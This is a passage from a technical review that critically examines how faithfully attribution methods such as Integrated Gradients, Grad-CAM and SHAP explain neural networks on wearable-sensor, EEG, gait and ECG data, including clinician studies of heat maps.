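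One study compared six methods on one synthetic and 20 public datasets. DeepLIFT SHAP ranked first for convolutional networks, and Shapley sampling ranked first for bidirectional LSTMs and transformers. On the LSTMs and transformers, IG and three related methods worked well on some datasets and failed on others. KernelSHAP had the lowest average faithfulness for all three network types.

Skewness and kurtosis don't capture evenness very well, because both divide by the spread. Suppose one method lowers the probability by 66% in every window, give or take a few points, and another lowers it by 99% in two windows out of three and by nothing in the third. The averages are equal, but the skewness is about 0 for the first method and −0.71 for the second, so the uneven method scores better. Kurtosis can also mislead. In one test it was high for KernelSHAP because almost all the falls were close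 to zero. The study's plots of the full distributions are easier to trust.

The fall may also be small because the network classifies the window with high confidence, regardless of the map's quality. Adjusting the network's confidence during training made the methods look more consistent but did not change their ranking.

Repeated recordings of the same people would be a more direct test. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) comes close to this by applying the same trained networks to ECGs from people with epilepsy at two visits some years apart. The networks checked pictures of single heartbeats for a dangerous delay in the heart's electrical recovery. One received plain black traces, and the other received traces with the relevant interval coloured in.

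All eight attribution methods, including IG and Grad-CAM, were more stable under small disturbances with the coloured version at both visits, even though it contains no extra information about the signal. This may be partly because the network for coloured traces was much more accurate. LRP was unstable with both versions, although Löffler and colleagues had found it relatively robust.

These results compare a group of 125 heartbeats from 17 people at the first visit with a group of 49 from seven people at the second. The benefit of colour recurred at the second visit, but the results don't show whether any one person's map stayed the same.

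Even a window's start time can change an IG map, as Getnet and colleagues found when heartbeats didn't line up with the resting baseline.

A worn motion sensor may also turn on its strap. Suppose a network outputs the magnitude of the acceleration, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, and the reading is (3, 4). With a baseline of zero, IG gives the axes scores of 1.8 and 3.2. If the sensor turns so that the same acceleration falls entirely on the x-axis, the reading becomes (5, 0) and the scores become 5 and 0. Both sets of scores are correct, and each adds up to the output of 5.

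The same holds for any network whose output doesn't depend on orientation, because the gradient rotates with the reading. For such a network, comparing each sensor's total score is fairer than comparing the scores of its axes. Most networks do depend on orientation, so rotation changes their output, and a faithful map should change too. Rotation also shifts gravity between the axes, which adds a constant offset of the kind that can change an IG map by itself.

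### Few tests use realistic sensor noise

Most stability tests add independent random noise to every reading. Real disturbances last longer, affect some channels more than others and often resemble the signal. Few tests of attribution maps use such disturbances, and none seems to compare IG or Grad-CAM maps before and after rotating or displacing a worn sensor.

The closest test on EEG still uses artificial noise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) compared relevance maps of the scalp with and without strong white noise for two of the large pre-trained EEG networks they studied, using LRP for one and input times gradient for the other. They also replaced the signals from electrodes over the most relevant brain region with noise. In the movement task, the maps became more diffuse but stayed focused on the centre of the head. When noise replaced the signals from the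 central electrodes, the relevance scores moved to neighbouring electrodes.

This looks reasonable, but Širca and colleagues compared the maps by eye and averaged them over many trials. They also included only correct predictions made with high confidence. At the strongest noise level, accuracy in the movement task fell by about 40 percentage points, so the maps leave out most of the cases in which a user would need a warning.

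In *TRIER* (2020), an ordinary network's high attribution scores moved or disappeared when Gaussian noise was added to sleep EEG. But the examples were chosen because the noise had made that network misclassify them, so a faithful map should have changed.

Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, do use recorded eye, muscle and motion artefacts. Their networks remove artefacts from EEG, and one of their checks is whether SmoothGrad scores are high when the artefact occurs. To test stability, however, they add Gaussian noise at 1% of the signal's amplitude, which has a ten-thousandth of its power. Their stability score at least corrects for the size of the map S:

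$$1 - \frac{\lVert S(y) - S(\tilde y)\rVert_1}{\lVert S(y)\rVert_1 + \lVert S(\tilde y)\rVert_1}$$

Here y is the original signal and ỹ the disturbed one.

Existing noise recordings and datasets could support better tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) adds recorded electrode motion, muscle noise and baseline drift to heartbeats, at levels up to equal noise and signal power, and measures how well the network still classifies them. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise* (2021) found that, with one method of turning ECGs into images, electrode movement and motion artefacts reduced performance more than baseline drift did. *REFIT* (2026), which deals with shifts in the placement of worn sensors, cites a benchmark dataset of displaced sensors.

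A map test could reuse these recordings if it also tracked the network's output. If an electrode artefact rearranges the map but leaves the output unchanged, the attribution method may be at fault, or the network may have produced the same output from different features of the signal. A deletion test on the disturbed window could help distinguish these explanations. If the artefact changes the output from "normal" to "ectopic beat", a faithful map should change too, and high scores on the artefact would be useful.

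## Attribution maps of movement recorded by worn sensors

Movement researchers have used attribution maps to look for faults in datasets, choose sensors, train language models and explain diagnoses based on gait. Most judged a map by whether it made sense for the movement being studied. When they also removed sensors or altered the network, the results sometimes contradicted the map.

### Recognising activities and recognising people

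*Explaining One-Dimensional Convolutional Models in Human Activity Recognition and Biometric Identification Tasks* (Aquino, Costa and Costa Filho, 2022) uses Grad-CAM to examine whether a network that recognises activities also learns who is performing them. The dataset, UniMiB-SHAR, contains recordings of 30 people who carried a phone in a pocket during nine everyday activities and eight kinds of fall. Each three-second window has 151 readings from the phone's three-axis accelerometer.

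The larger convolutional network trained by Aquino and colleagues labelled 97.8% of windows correctly when the same people appeared in the training and test data, but only 75.5% when the nine test people were new. They also trained 17 networks of the same design, one for each activity, to identify the person, with an average accuracy of 93.7%. In the walking windows they show, the attribution maps highlighted the smallest part of the signal for the network tested on new people, more for the one tested on the people it was trained on, and the most for the identification network. They conclude that a network tested on familiar people has partly learned their personal way of moving.

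The gap in accuracy supports this conclusion better than the maps do. The researchers left out Grad-CAM's ReLU, rescaled each map from 0 to 1, and in most figures highlighted only scores above 0.7. Scores of −3, −1, 0 and 1 at four positions, for example, would become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the third position would be highlighted even though it contributes nothing. The size of the highlighted area therefore depends heavily on the lowest and highest scores in the window.

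Aquino and colleagues also compared the larger network with a smaller one, whose maps highlighted shorter stretches. They suggest that the larger network had learned more complex patterns and would be less sensitive to noise. But going by the published layer sizes, each position in the smaller network's last layer depends on 46 readings, or 0.92 seconds, while each position in the larger network's last layer depends on 218, which is longer than the window. This probably explains some of the difference between the maps. It also means that a short highlighted stretch in the larger network's map doesn't show that the network used only the readings in that stretch.

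Another argument is based on the finding that the networks were better at identifying people from the activities they recognised better, with a correlation of 0.78 across the nine everyday activities. The amount of data could also explain this correlation, because networks usually do better with more examples whatever the task, and there are 1,738 windows of walking but only 153 of standing up from a chair.

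The most useful result is that the maps revealed a fault in the dataset. In some windows recorded while people were sitting down, lying down or standing up, the smaller network's maps highlighted abrupt jumps in the signal. In one window, the y-axis went from −10 to 1.3 and the z-axis from 2.8 to −9.2 between neighbouring readings, 0.02 seconds apart. The combined magnitude of the two axes is close to gravity both before and after the jump, so the phone would have had to turn by more than 110 degrees in that time. The researchers suspect a fault in the sensor or the recording app, or that pieces of separate trials were joined together.

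These jumps are visible in the raw data, so this finding doesn't depend on the map being faithful. It is less certain that the network relied on them. Smoothing out a jump, or adding one to a clean window, would have tested this directly. Aquino and colleagues instead point out that recognition of sitting down fell from about 98% to 44% on new people. That fits their explanation, but the drop could also be because the dataset has only 200 windows of sitting down.

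### Removing whole sensors

*Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* (2026) compares attribution scores with the effect of losing a sensor. It uses MHEALTH, a dataset recorded from ten people doing 12 activities with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The 23 channels come from three accelerometers, two gyroscopes, two magnetometers and an ECG. The magnetometers measure the surrounding magnetic field, so they respond to orientation. An LSTM trained on ten-second windows from eight people reached 98.2% accuracy on the other two.

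The researchers removed a sensor by setting all its channels to zero, then ran the same network again. For IG, they used a zero baseline and averaged the absolute scores over 16 windows. They also estimated Shapley values from 32 windows, treating each sensor as one unit.

| Sensor | Loss of accuracy when removed (percentage points) | Share of the total IG score |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle magnetometer | 47.1 | 1.4% |
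| Wrist accelerometer | 15.8 | 48.6% |
| Ankle accelerometer | 15.2 | 18.2% |
| Wrist magnetometer | 10.5 | 1.1% |
| Chest accelerometer | 10.1 | 22.2% |
| Wrist gyroscope | 3.8 | 3.6% |
| Chest ECG | 0.0 | 0.6% |
| Ankle gyroscope | −0.2 | 4.3% |

The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.26, although the study describes its methods as largely in agreement. Removing the ankle magnetometer reduced performance far more than removing any other sensor, yet IG ranked it sixth of eight. Shapley sampling gave nearly the same order as IG, with the accelerometers at the top and the magnetometers and ECG at the bottom.

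The researchers suggest that the ankle magnetometer acts as a gate, which is possible in principle. Suppose a model's output equals the accelerometer reading when the magnetometer reading is above 0.1 and is zero otherwise, with a steep but smooth transition. If both readings are 2 and the baseline is zero, the output switches on after 5% of the path. IG then attributes 1.9 to the accelerometer and 0.1 to the magnetometer, although setting the magnetometer reading to zero would remove the whole output.

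Another possible explanation is that the IG maps cover only the score of the predicted class. If the magnetometer mainly lowers the score for "running" during jogging, it will barely appear in the map for "jogging", but removing it may change the prediction to "running". Applying IG to the difference between the two class scores would reveal this effect.

The 16 windows may also have been unrepresentative, since there was little more than one per activity. Without the ankle magnetometer, accuracy fell by almost 100 percentage points for jogging, 77 for running and 42 for climbing stairs. This sensor did have high scores in the separate IG maps for jogging and running.

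The Shapley result is harder to explain. Shapley sampling adds the sensors in random orders, and with eight sensors the ankle magnetometer comes last in about one order in eight. Adding it last reverses the removal test, which lowered the probability of the correct activity by 0.50 on average. Its Shapley value should therefore be substantial, unless adding it earlier tends to lower the score or the 32 windows were unusual. Until someone resolves this, the agreement between IG and Shapley sampling is weak evidence that either is right.

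The removal test also has a weakness. When channels are standardised, setting one to zero simulates a sensor stuck at its training average. The training data never paired running at the ankle accelerometer with a constant magnetometer reading, so some of the lost accuracy may come from that unfamiliar combination. The test still suits an engineer who wants to know what happens if the magnetometer gets stuck in a device that already uses this network.

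Someone designing a cheaper device needs to know how well a network would do without the sensor, and finding out requires training a new one. The new network might do well by relying on the ankle accelerometer instead. The study acknowledges the need for retraining, but it also suggests the wrist and ankle accelerometers as a minimal set without training a network on them.

### What a ranking of sensors leaves out

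The study turned its maps into a ranking with a formula of a kind that is common in this field. For a sensor g with |g| channels, its importance over N windows is

$$I_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T\,|g|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d\in g}\big|r^{(n)}_{t,d}\big|$$

where $r^{(n)}_{t,d}$ is the attribution score in window n.

Averaging absolute scores over time understates short events. Suppose a landing produces ten readings with a score of 1 each in a window of 500 readings, and the channel's other scores are zero. The channel's average is 0.02. A second channel whose scores alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 has an average of 0.05 and ranks higher, even though its scores add up to zero and the first channel's add up to 10. Adding the signed scores within each window before taking the absolute value would rank the landing first, but opposite signs could then cancel, so both figures are worth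 reporting.

If only one axis of a three-axis sensor affects the prediction, averaging attribution across the axes gives the sensor a third of the score that summing would. Averaging makes sense for comparing channels, but summing is better for choosing between sensors, because an engineer who buys a three-axis sensor gets all three axes.

Averaging over windows makes the sensor ranking depend on the mix of activities. Jumping accounts for 36 of the 1,351 test windows in the MHEALTH study, so a sensor needed only for jumping would have a very low average attribution over the whole test set. Ranking the sensors separately for each activity avoids this problem.

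The researchers resampled their windows 1,000 times, and the three accelerometers ranked in the top three every time. This shows that a few unusual windows did not produce the result. Resampling can't reveal an error that affects every window or make up for activities missing from the original 16.

For nearly every activity, the IG scores rose over the last five to ten time steps. The study attributes this to the LSTM, which produces its label from its final state. A physiotherapist who saw only the map might mistake the rise for a sign of a late movement.

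### Body points in video

*Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) compares how SHAP and Grad-CAM rank body parts. Its data are poses, the positions of body points in video, rather than readings from worn sensors. One dataset has 557 videos of infants at risk of cerebral palsy, with 29 points on each body. The other, NTU RGB+D, has 56,880 videos of 60 activities, of which the paper explains three, using 19 points. Both networks are graph convolutional networks, which pass information between connected body points.

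SHAP and Grad-CAM ranked the body points differently on both datasets, though they agreed on the knees for one infant with cerebral palsy. To check the rankings, the researchers changed the network's learned weights for the highest-ranked points and measured how much performance fell. It fell more with either method's ranking than with a random order. On the three activities, accuracy fell further with Grad-CAM's ranking than with SHAP's. The researchers acknowledge that the test may favour Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM gets its scores from inside the network, where the test makes its changes.

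Grad-CAM's ranking depended strongly on the layer chosen. Maps from the early branches of the networks had rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.16 with the map from the final attention layer. Even two layers in the main branch had a correlation of only 0.24 on the activities and −0.13 on the infants. In the infant network, the final attention layer selects important moments and activates all body points together, so ranking the points from that layer gave erratic results. With worn sensors, the usual advice to use the last layer could likewise give a poor ranking of sensors if the network has attention over time and keeps its channels separate.

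### Teaching a language model with attribution maps

Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, used attribution maps to train a language model that labels an activity and explains the label in words. They tested it on seven datasets with 3 to 79 channels. Six of these cover between four and 30 people each, and the seventh consists of day-long recordings from the wrist. The training works as follows:

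1. Train an ordinary classifier and compute IG and SHAP maps for each training window.
2. Make the scores non-negative and combine the two maps by taking the square root of their product. A reading that scores zero in either map then scores zero in the combined one.
3. Convert the highest-scoring regions into short text records that give the channel, the approximate time and the strength.
4. Have a large language model write an explanation from these records.
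5. Train a smaller language model to produce the explanation and the label from the sensor data.

The finished model runs without the maps, the classifier or the large language model. It averaged 84.4% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the best ordinary classifier. Rastogi and colleagues then repeated the training with other maps, once for each setting. The last column shows how well the model's observations about the signal matched those in the reference explanations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

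| Scores used in training | Accuracy | Match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| IG and SHAP combined | 84.4% | 21.5 |
| SHAP only | 82.6% | 19.4 |
| Randomly shuffled scores | 82.2% | 8.7 |
| IG only | 81.6% | 21.9 |
| No scores | 80.7% | 0.0 |
| Least relevant 10% of channels | 79.9% | 5.0 |

Shuffled scores gave higher accuracy than IG alone, so accuracy is a poor measure of map quality here. The settings differ more clearly in how well they match the reference explanations, but this comparison is partly circular. The large language model wrote those explanations from the attribution maps, so a model that never saw any maps was bound to match them poorly.

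Five people compared explanations without knowing how the models had been trained. In 82.4% of judgments, they preferred explanations based on the combined maps to explanations based on no maps. Explanations based on shuffled scores would have been a better comparison, because people may prefer any explanation that names a sensor and a time.

The language model's explanations also come from attribution maps of a different model. On MHEALTH, the type of classifier used to make the maps was 72.1% accurate, while the language model was 98.2% accurate, so the language model must have processed many windows differently. Its explanation may describe the signal correctly without giving the reason for its own label. Five experts gave an average rating of 4.15 out of 5 for how well the signal supported the cited evidence, but this doesn't measure whether the model used that evidence.

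### Explaining gait

Explanations of gait can affect a diagnosis, but researchers seldom test whether they are faithful. Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, reviewed 31 studies published up to October 2024. Eleven used SHAP, seven used LRP, four used LIME or a variant of it, and four used Grad-CAM. The review's lists of methods don't include IG. Many studies explained computed features such as stride length, and most recorded people with cameras or force plates in a laboratory.

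Only one of the 31 studies reported how faithfully its explanations represented the model. It used a variant of LIME on data from 2,313 people. The review also rated each study's quality with a checklist that mostly concerns design and reporting. Every study scored between 83% and 92%, so a high score evidently doesn't mean that anyone tested the maps.

Creagh and colleagues (2021) used smartphones to record how people with multiple sclerosis walk. They classified the recordings with a convolutional network and used LRP to explain its output. According to the review by Xiang and colleagues, the participants were 24 healthy people, 52 with mild and 21 with moderate multiple sclerosis. These groups add up to 97, but the review gives the total as 93. According to the review, motion artefacts made the relevance scores less consistent.

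The groups also differ by sex. Eighteen of the 24 healthy people were men, but only 23 of the 73 people with multiple sclerosis were. A rule that classified every man as healthy and every woman as ill would be right for 75% of the healthy group and 68% of the patients, which is far better than chance. Men and women differ on average in height and stride, so a network could partly infer a person's sex from the phone's recordings.

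An attribution map is unlikely to reveal such a shortcut. Both the disease and a person's build can change the impact of a step, so the map might highlight footfalls whether the network relies on signs of the disease or on signs of build. Testing the network on women alone would be more informative, because it could not use sex to separate the groups.

### Delayed influence between channels

When a heel strikes the ground, the shock travels up the leg, so a sensor at the ankle registers it slightly before one at the hip. An attribution map gives each peak a score but doesn't show that one led to the other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, from July 2026, argues that "flat" scores of this kind are inadequate for time series because they do not separate direct influence from influence passed on through another reading.

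The argument concerns scores averaged over many windows, for models that forecast readings. In this argument, only a model's behaviour on data that can occur matters. An input should score zero if it adds no information about the output once all the other inputs are known.

For the heel strike, let a be the peak at the ankle and h the later peak at the hip, with h = 0.4a plus some variation from muscles, clothing and sensor noise. Suppose a = 5 and h = 2, and a network outputs h. IG with a baseline of zero attributes 2 to the hip and 0 to the ankle. Zero is correct for the ankle because the network never uses the ankle peak, even though that peak led to the hip peak in the body. In the paper's own experiment, where the later reading was a noisy effect of the earlier one, IG also gave the earlier reading 0 when the model used only the later one. It gave the earlier reading 0.40 when the model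 used both. This experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that IG confuses direct and passed-on influence.

The earlier IG failure, in which two models agree on all data that can occur, arose only because the later reading was an exact function of the earlier one. Suppose the hip reading h always equals 0.4 times the ankle reading a, and a second network outputs 2h − 0.4a, which equals h on every recording that can occur. IG now gives the hip a score of 4 and the ankle a score of −2, and the paper counts the ankle's score as an error.

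An engineer might disagree, because the ankle's score of −2 reflects what happens if the ankle sensor fails and reads zero. The second network's output rises from 2 to 4, while the first network's output stays at 2. The paper's verdict also depends on the relation being exact. With the slightest noise at the hip, the ankle reading does have a direct influence on the second network by the paper's definition, although the network hasn't changed. Exact relations are unlikely between separate sensors on a leg, but more likely when one channel is computed from another, as with the body acceleration in the UCI phone dataset.

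IG has a more serious limitation when a network responds to the relation between the two peaks. Suppose one network outputs a·h, where a is the ankle reading at its peak and h is the hip reading at the expected delay after that peak. Another outputs a + 2.5h. For a = 5 and h = 2, both outputs are 10, and IG gives each peak a score of 5 in both networks. But if the shock reaches the hip later than expected, so that h is zero, the first output falls to 0 and the second only to 5. A doctor looking for abnormal timing between the joints would want to know which network is in use, but can't determine this from the IG map.

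Four runs of the network can. Writing f(a, h) for the output, we can remove each peak separately and then both together:

$$f(a,h) - f(a,0) - f(0,h) + f(0,0)$$

The result is 10 for the network that multiplies the peaks and 0 for the one that adds them. We could also shift the hip channel by a few readings and measure how much the output changes. This tests the delay directly and keeps the shape of the signal.

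The paper instead proposes a larger table, with an entry for each source channel, each time step and each channel being forecast. If a model forecasts the next hip reading, this table can record how an earlier ankle reading influenced that forecast. An activity classifier outputs classes, so its table reduces to one ordinary attribution map per class and still has no entry for the relation between ankle and hip. The paper also doesn't settle how to calculate such a table correctly. Two existing methods that it describes as promising, FIT and WinIT, replace missing readings with realistic ones, but in the paper's experiment both gave a score of zero to an earlier reading that the model used directly.

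## Attribution maps of electrocardiograms beside cardiologists' readings

The electrocardiogram (ECG) is one of the few sensor recordings in which experts can mark where the evidence for a label should be. Each heartbeat has three main parts: the P wave, a small bump as the upper chambers activate; the QRS complex, a tall spike as the lower chambers activate; and the T wave, a broader bump as the lower chambers recover. Many diagnoses show up in a known part of the heartbeat. A premature beat from the lower chambers has a wide, misshapen QRS complex, and first-degree atrioventricular block is a long delay between the P wave and the QRS complex.

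A standard recording has twelve leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Four of them are sums and differences of two others, so many networks take only eight as input. Even these eight contain overlapping information, so a network may not need the leads that a doctor would consult. For instance, Turbé and colleagues' networks relied almost entirely on one lead for a condition that doctors diagnose from several.

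### The share of the QRS complex

Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, applied Grad-CAM and IG to a network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes, such as normal beats and premature beats from the lower chambers. The recordings come from 47 people. Each window contains 187 readings from one lead, covering 519 milliseconds centred on the tip of the QRS complex. The network was 98.5% accurate.

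For correctly classified beats, the researchers added up the scores within each wave. The QRS complex received 61.4% of the total, the P wave 19.7%, the T wave 14.2% and the flat stretches 4.7%. They consider this close to the way cardiologists read an ECG, and they deserve credit for going on to test the maps:

- Deleting the top-scored 20% of the window lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random deletion.
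- Restoring only the top 30% brought back 91.3% of the original confidence.
- After they randomised the network's weights, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.18.
- Under strong random noise (10 decibels), the share of the QRS complex fell only slightly, to 58.9%.

The deletion result is weaker than it looks. A fifth of the window is 37 readings, about the width of a QRS complex, so the test probably came close to erasing the spike. Deleting the 37 readings furthest from zero, without using the network, might have done as well and would have been a more demanding comparison than random deletion.

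The network also receives four numbers that describe the intervals between heartbeats, but the maps cover only the waveform. The intervals matter most for premature beats that start above the lower chambers, since these beats can look almost normal apart from arriving early. Fatima and colleagues report that the scores for this class were spread more widely over the window. The network may have relied largely on the intervals to identify these beats.

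The paper doesn't say how it combined the Grad-CAM and IG scores, or which baseline it used for IG. Some of its other numbers are inconsistent (the F1 score for fusion beats is 0.70 in one table and 0.77 in another), so the percentages may be unreliable too.

### What height alone would produce

IG favours tall waves because it multiplies by the distance from the baseline. To estimate roughly how much, suppose each part of the heartbeat is a triangle with typical dimensions: the P wave is 0.15 millivolts high and 110 milliseconds long, the QRS complex 1 millivolt and 100 milliseconds, and the T wave 0.3 millivolts and 160 milliseconds. If the average gradient has the same size everywhere, each part's share of the absolute scores equals its share of the area between the signal and the baseline.

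The result depends on what a baseline of zero means. It could be the flat line between waves, but in standardised data, such as this study's, it is the channel's average. In this example, at 75 beats a minute, that average is about 0.1 millivolts above the flat line.

| Part of the beat | Reported share | Equal score for every reading | Height alone, zero at the flat line | Height alone, zero at the average |
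|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRS complex | 61.4% | 19% | 74% | 55% |
| P wave | 19.7% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| T wave | 14.2% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| Flat stretches | 4.7% | 46% | 0% | 32% |

In this example, signal height alone would give the QRS complex a share between 55% and 74%, whatever the network had learned. Its 61.4% looks impressive only against the 25% for each part that Fatima and colleagues use as a comparison. The P wave's share is more interesting because it exceeds what height would produce, though Grad-CAM, which doesn't multiply by the signal, may have contributed to the excess.

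The T wave's low share is partly due to the window, which ends 261 milliseconds after the tip of the QRS complex, while a T wave typically ends about 350 milliseconds after it. In the example, the window contains less than half of the T wave, although the paper states that 99% of beats were complete.

The randomisation check is inconclusive. A correlation of 0.18 shows that the learned weights affect the order of the scores. But if it was calculated on signed scores, the correlation could fall this far while the tall QRS complex kept most of the absolute total. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested IG on photographs. The QRS complex's share in the randomised network's maps is not reported. If it were still near 60%, the original 61.4% would be very weak evidence of what the network had learned.

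A zero baseline causes the opposite problem when the evidence is a missing feature. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver and the P wave disappears. A network might recognise the condition from the flat stretch where the P wave should be. If the signal in that stretch exactly equals the baseline, IG gives it an attribution of zero. For the diagnosis "low QRS voltage", a flat line is the most extreme case. A network might well score the baseline higher than the patient's recording, and the attributions would then add up to a negative number for a correct diagnosis.

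*CardioLoom* (2026), a large general-purpose ECG model, uses IG with an all-zero ECG as its baseline. Its developers checked completeness for every map, which catches arithmetic errors but does not prevent wave height from affecting the scores. They also displayed only positive scores and scaled each lead separately. If the scaling applies to the traces, viewers can't see which leads had the largest voltages, which they would need to know to judge how far height explains the map. The 149 examples come from the recordings with the highest predicted probabilities, so they probably include few of the doubtful cases where a doctor would most want an explanation.

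### Comparing methods on the same ECGs

Direct comparisons of attribution methods give conflicting results for Grad-CAM. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) tested eleven methods on three measures and ranked Grad-CAM first. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested twelve methods and found that Grad-CAM was the worst at identifying the important readings.

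Arends and colleagues worked on a much larger scale than most. They had 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients, each reduced to a median beat, which is one representative heartbeat per lead. For each of nine diagnoses they trained ten networks with different random seeds, and they produced more than 1.5 million maps in all. Every diagnosis had an average AUROC above 0.95. (AUROC measures how well a network ranks patients with a condition above those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

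In their deletion test, they replaced the top-scored 30% of the data in steps of 1%, using values interpolated from neighbouring readings plus some noise. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad and to about 0.65 with the plain gradient, input times gradient and DeepLIFT SHAP. It fell to about 0.75 with most other methods but was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM.

The two studies measured different things. A method does well on two of the three measures in the 2022 study if its high scores fall on the right part of the recording. Even a broad Grad-CAM peak can do this, and Löffler and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's high scores fell within the labelled stretch. Arends and colleagues' network took a single beat as input and repeatedly halved its time resolution. Six halvings would turn 600 readings into about nine positions, so Grad-CAM could hardly separate one wave from the next. The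 network also mixes the leads, so Grad-CAM can't score one lead higher than another, while the other methods can highlight single readings from single leads. Grad-CAM may be good enough to find an abnormal beat in a long recording but poor at showing which parts of a single beat influenced the network's output.

SmoothGrad's maps also agreed best between seeds, with an average correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. But they still correlated with the original maps after Arends and colleagues randomised the entire network, as did those of the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the shape of a heartbeat rather than from anything the networks learned. The deletion test doesn't seem to have included a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the added noise.

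Arends and colleagues cite implementation invariance and treat the moderate agreement between attribution maps from differently seeded networks as a weakness of the methods. But that axiom concerns networks that compute the same function, so it doesn't cover retrained networks, some of which may have learned to use different leads.

Input times gradient didn't correlate with the plain gradient, but it correlated moderately with IG and related methods. Arends and colleagues explain that multiplying by the input shifts the scores towards the prominent waves. Agreement between IG and input times gradient is therefore weak evidence that the QRS complex matters, since the multiplication raises its scores in both methods.

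*Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* compared nine methods on a network that measures the intervals and amplitudes of an ECG. The task suits this comparison because a measurement such as QRS width has a defined location. Medical experts judged the maps, and the researchers ran a perturbation test. No method was consistently best, though some were clearly worse. Storås, who contributed to this paper, also led a reader study described below.

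### Agreement with marked waves and leads

Menadjiev and colleagues applied GRAIL, their method for scoring whole waves, to ECG databases in which cardiologists had marked the waves. The QRS complex, where a cardiologist would look, had the highest total score in 31 of 40 premature beats from the lower chambers and a positive score in all 40. GRAIL replaces a wave with one typical of normal beats instead of a flat line, so the score depends on how unusual the wave is and not directly on its height.

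This shows only that the scores are plausible, although Menadjiev and colleagues say it proves that the method is faithful. The QRS complex is the most abnormal part of these beats, so a program that measured each wave's difference from normal, without using the network, would probably pick it too.

Agreement also depends on how a method draws its results. GRAIL gives each wave a score, then spreads it over the readings in that wave. The researchers tried six ways of spreading the same wave scores and compared the maps with the cardiologists' marks. Agreement, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, ranged from 0.41 to 0.69, even though the importance of each wave stayed the same. The highest value came from giving every reading in a wave an equal score, which naturally fits a marked interval best.

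A second task was to detect left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The network received the patient's age and sex as well as the ECG, and GRAIL can score these on the same scale as the waves. In 40 recordings, the average absolute score was 1.66 for age, 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex, and age ranked first in 62.5% of cases. Changing only the age to a typical value moved the output by about as much as its score implied, which supports the finding.

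Counting age and sex as possible answers reduced the share of recordings in which the expected wave ranked first from 57.5% to 32.5%, while the faithfulness score stayed at 0.60. The new explanation showed that the network often relied more on the patient's age than on any part of the heartbeat, yet it would seem much worse if judged by the cardiologists' marks. An ordinary heat map over the same ECG could not have shown this reliance on age, just as the maps in the arrhythmia study could not show the intervals between beats.

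For 20 three-lead recordings, GRAIL gave 39.8% of the total score to lead V1, 36.6% to lead I and 23.5% to lead II. Menadjiev and colleagues point out that this matches the Sokolow–Lyon criterion, a common rule for diagnosing hypertrophy, which uses V1 and not lead II. But the rule's usual form doesn't use lead I either, and lead I scored almost as much as V1. With so few recordings, this result supports at most the low rank of lead II.

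### What clinicians made of the maps

Menadjiev and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their explanations help doctors. The studies of doctors' views on attribution maps are small, and their conclusions differ.

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, showed Grad-CAM maps to two practising physicians, one in the United Kingdom and one in Denmark. Neither was a cardiologist; their experience was in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology. The network predicted a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG, which doctors can't do by eye, and was right 74% of the time. Each physician commented on the maps in an interview and wrote a summary without knowing the patients' sex. The two then discussed their impressions and agreed on a verdict.

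Neither physician could find an ECG feature that consistently matched the highlighted areas. They had expected the map to mark the same part of every QRS complex, but it usually didn't. They concluded that the maps were not useful and became less confident in the network.

Grad-CAM could hardly have met their expectation, because its maps were too coarse. The last convolutional layer had only five positions for ten seconds of signal, so the researchers used the layer before it. Even if that layer had four times as many positions, each would cover half a second, which is more than half a heartbeat at a normal rate. In an earlier study, the same method had highlighted the downward slope of the QRS spike, which lasts a few hundredths of a second. Storås and colleagues suggest that using single median beats might make the maps easier to read.

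The maps also differed by sex. Of the women's maps, 93.3% were almost entirely dark, meaning low scores throughout, compared with 60% of the men's. The physicians guessed that the network detects male features and classifies a recording as female when it finds none. Grad-CAM itself could also produce this pattern. If the network has a single output that rises for men, evidence for "female" is negative, and Grad-CAM's ReLU sets it to zero.

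*Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) examined a task that doctors do perform, recognising a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. For each of 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, three clinicians first judged the ECG without a map, then rated how relevant and helpful the map was. Arends and colleagues cite an average rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3, slightly better than neutral.

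Cardiologists were far more enthusiastic in another survey, reported in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*. Twelve of them read short reports that a language model had written from SHAP scores. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. A written report is easier to follow than a heat map. But the cardiologists saw only a few representative beats, and the survey apparently didn't test whether they would notice a wrong prediction or a wrong explanation. The ratings would not show whether the reports raise trust in wrong predictions as much as in correct ones, which would be harmful.

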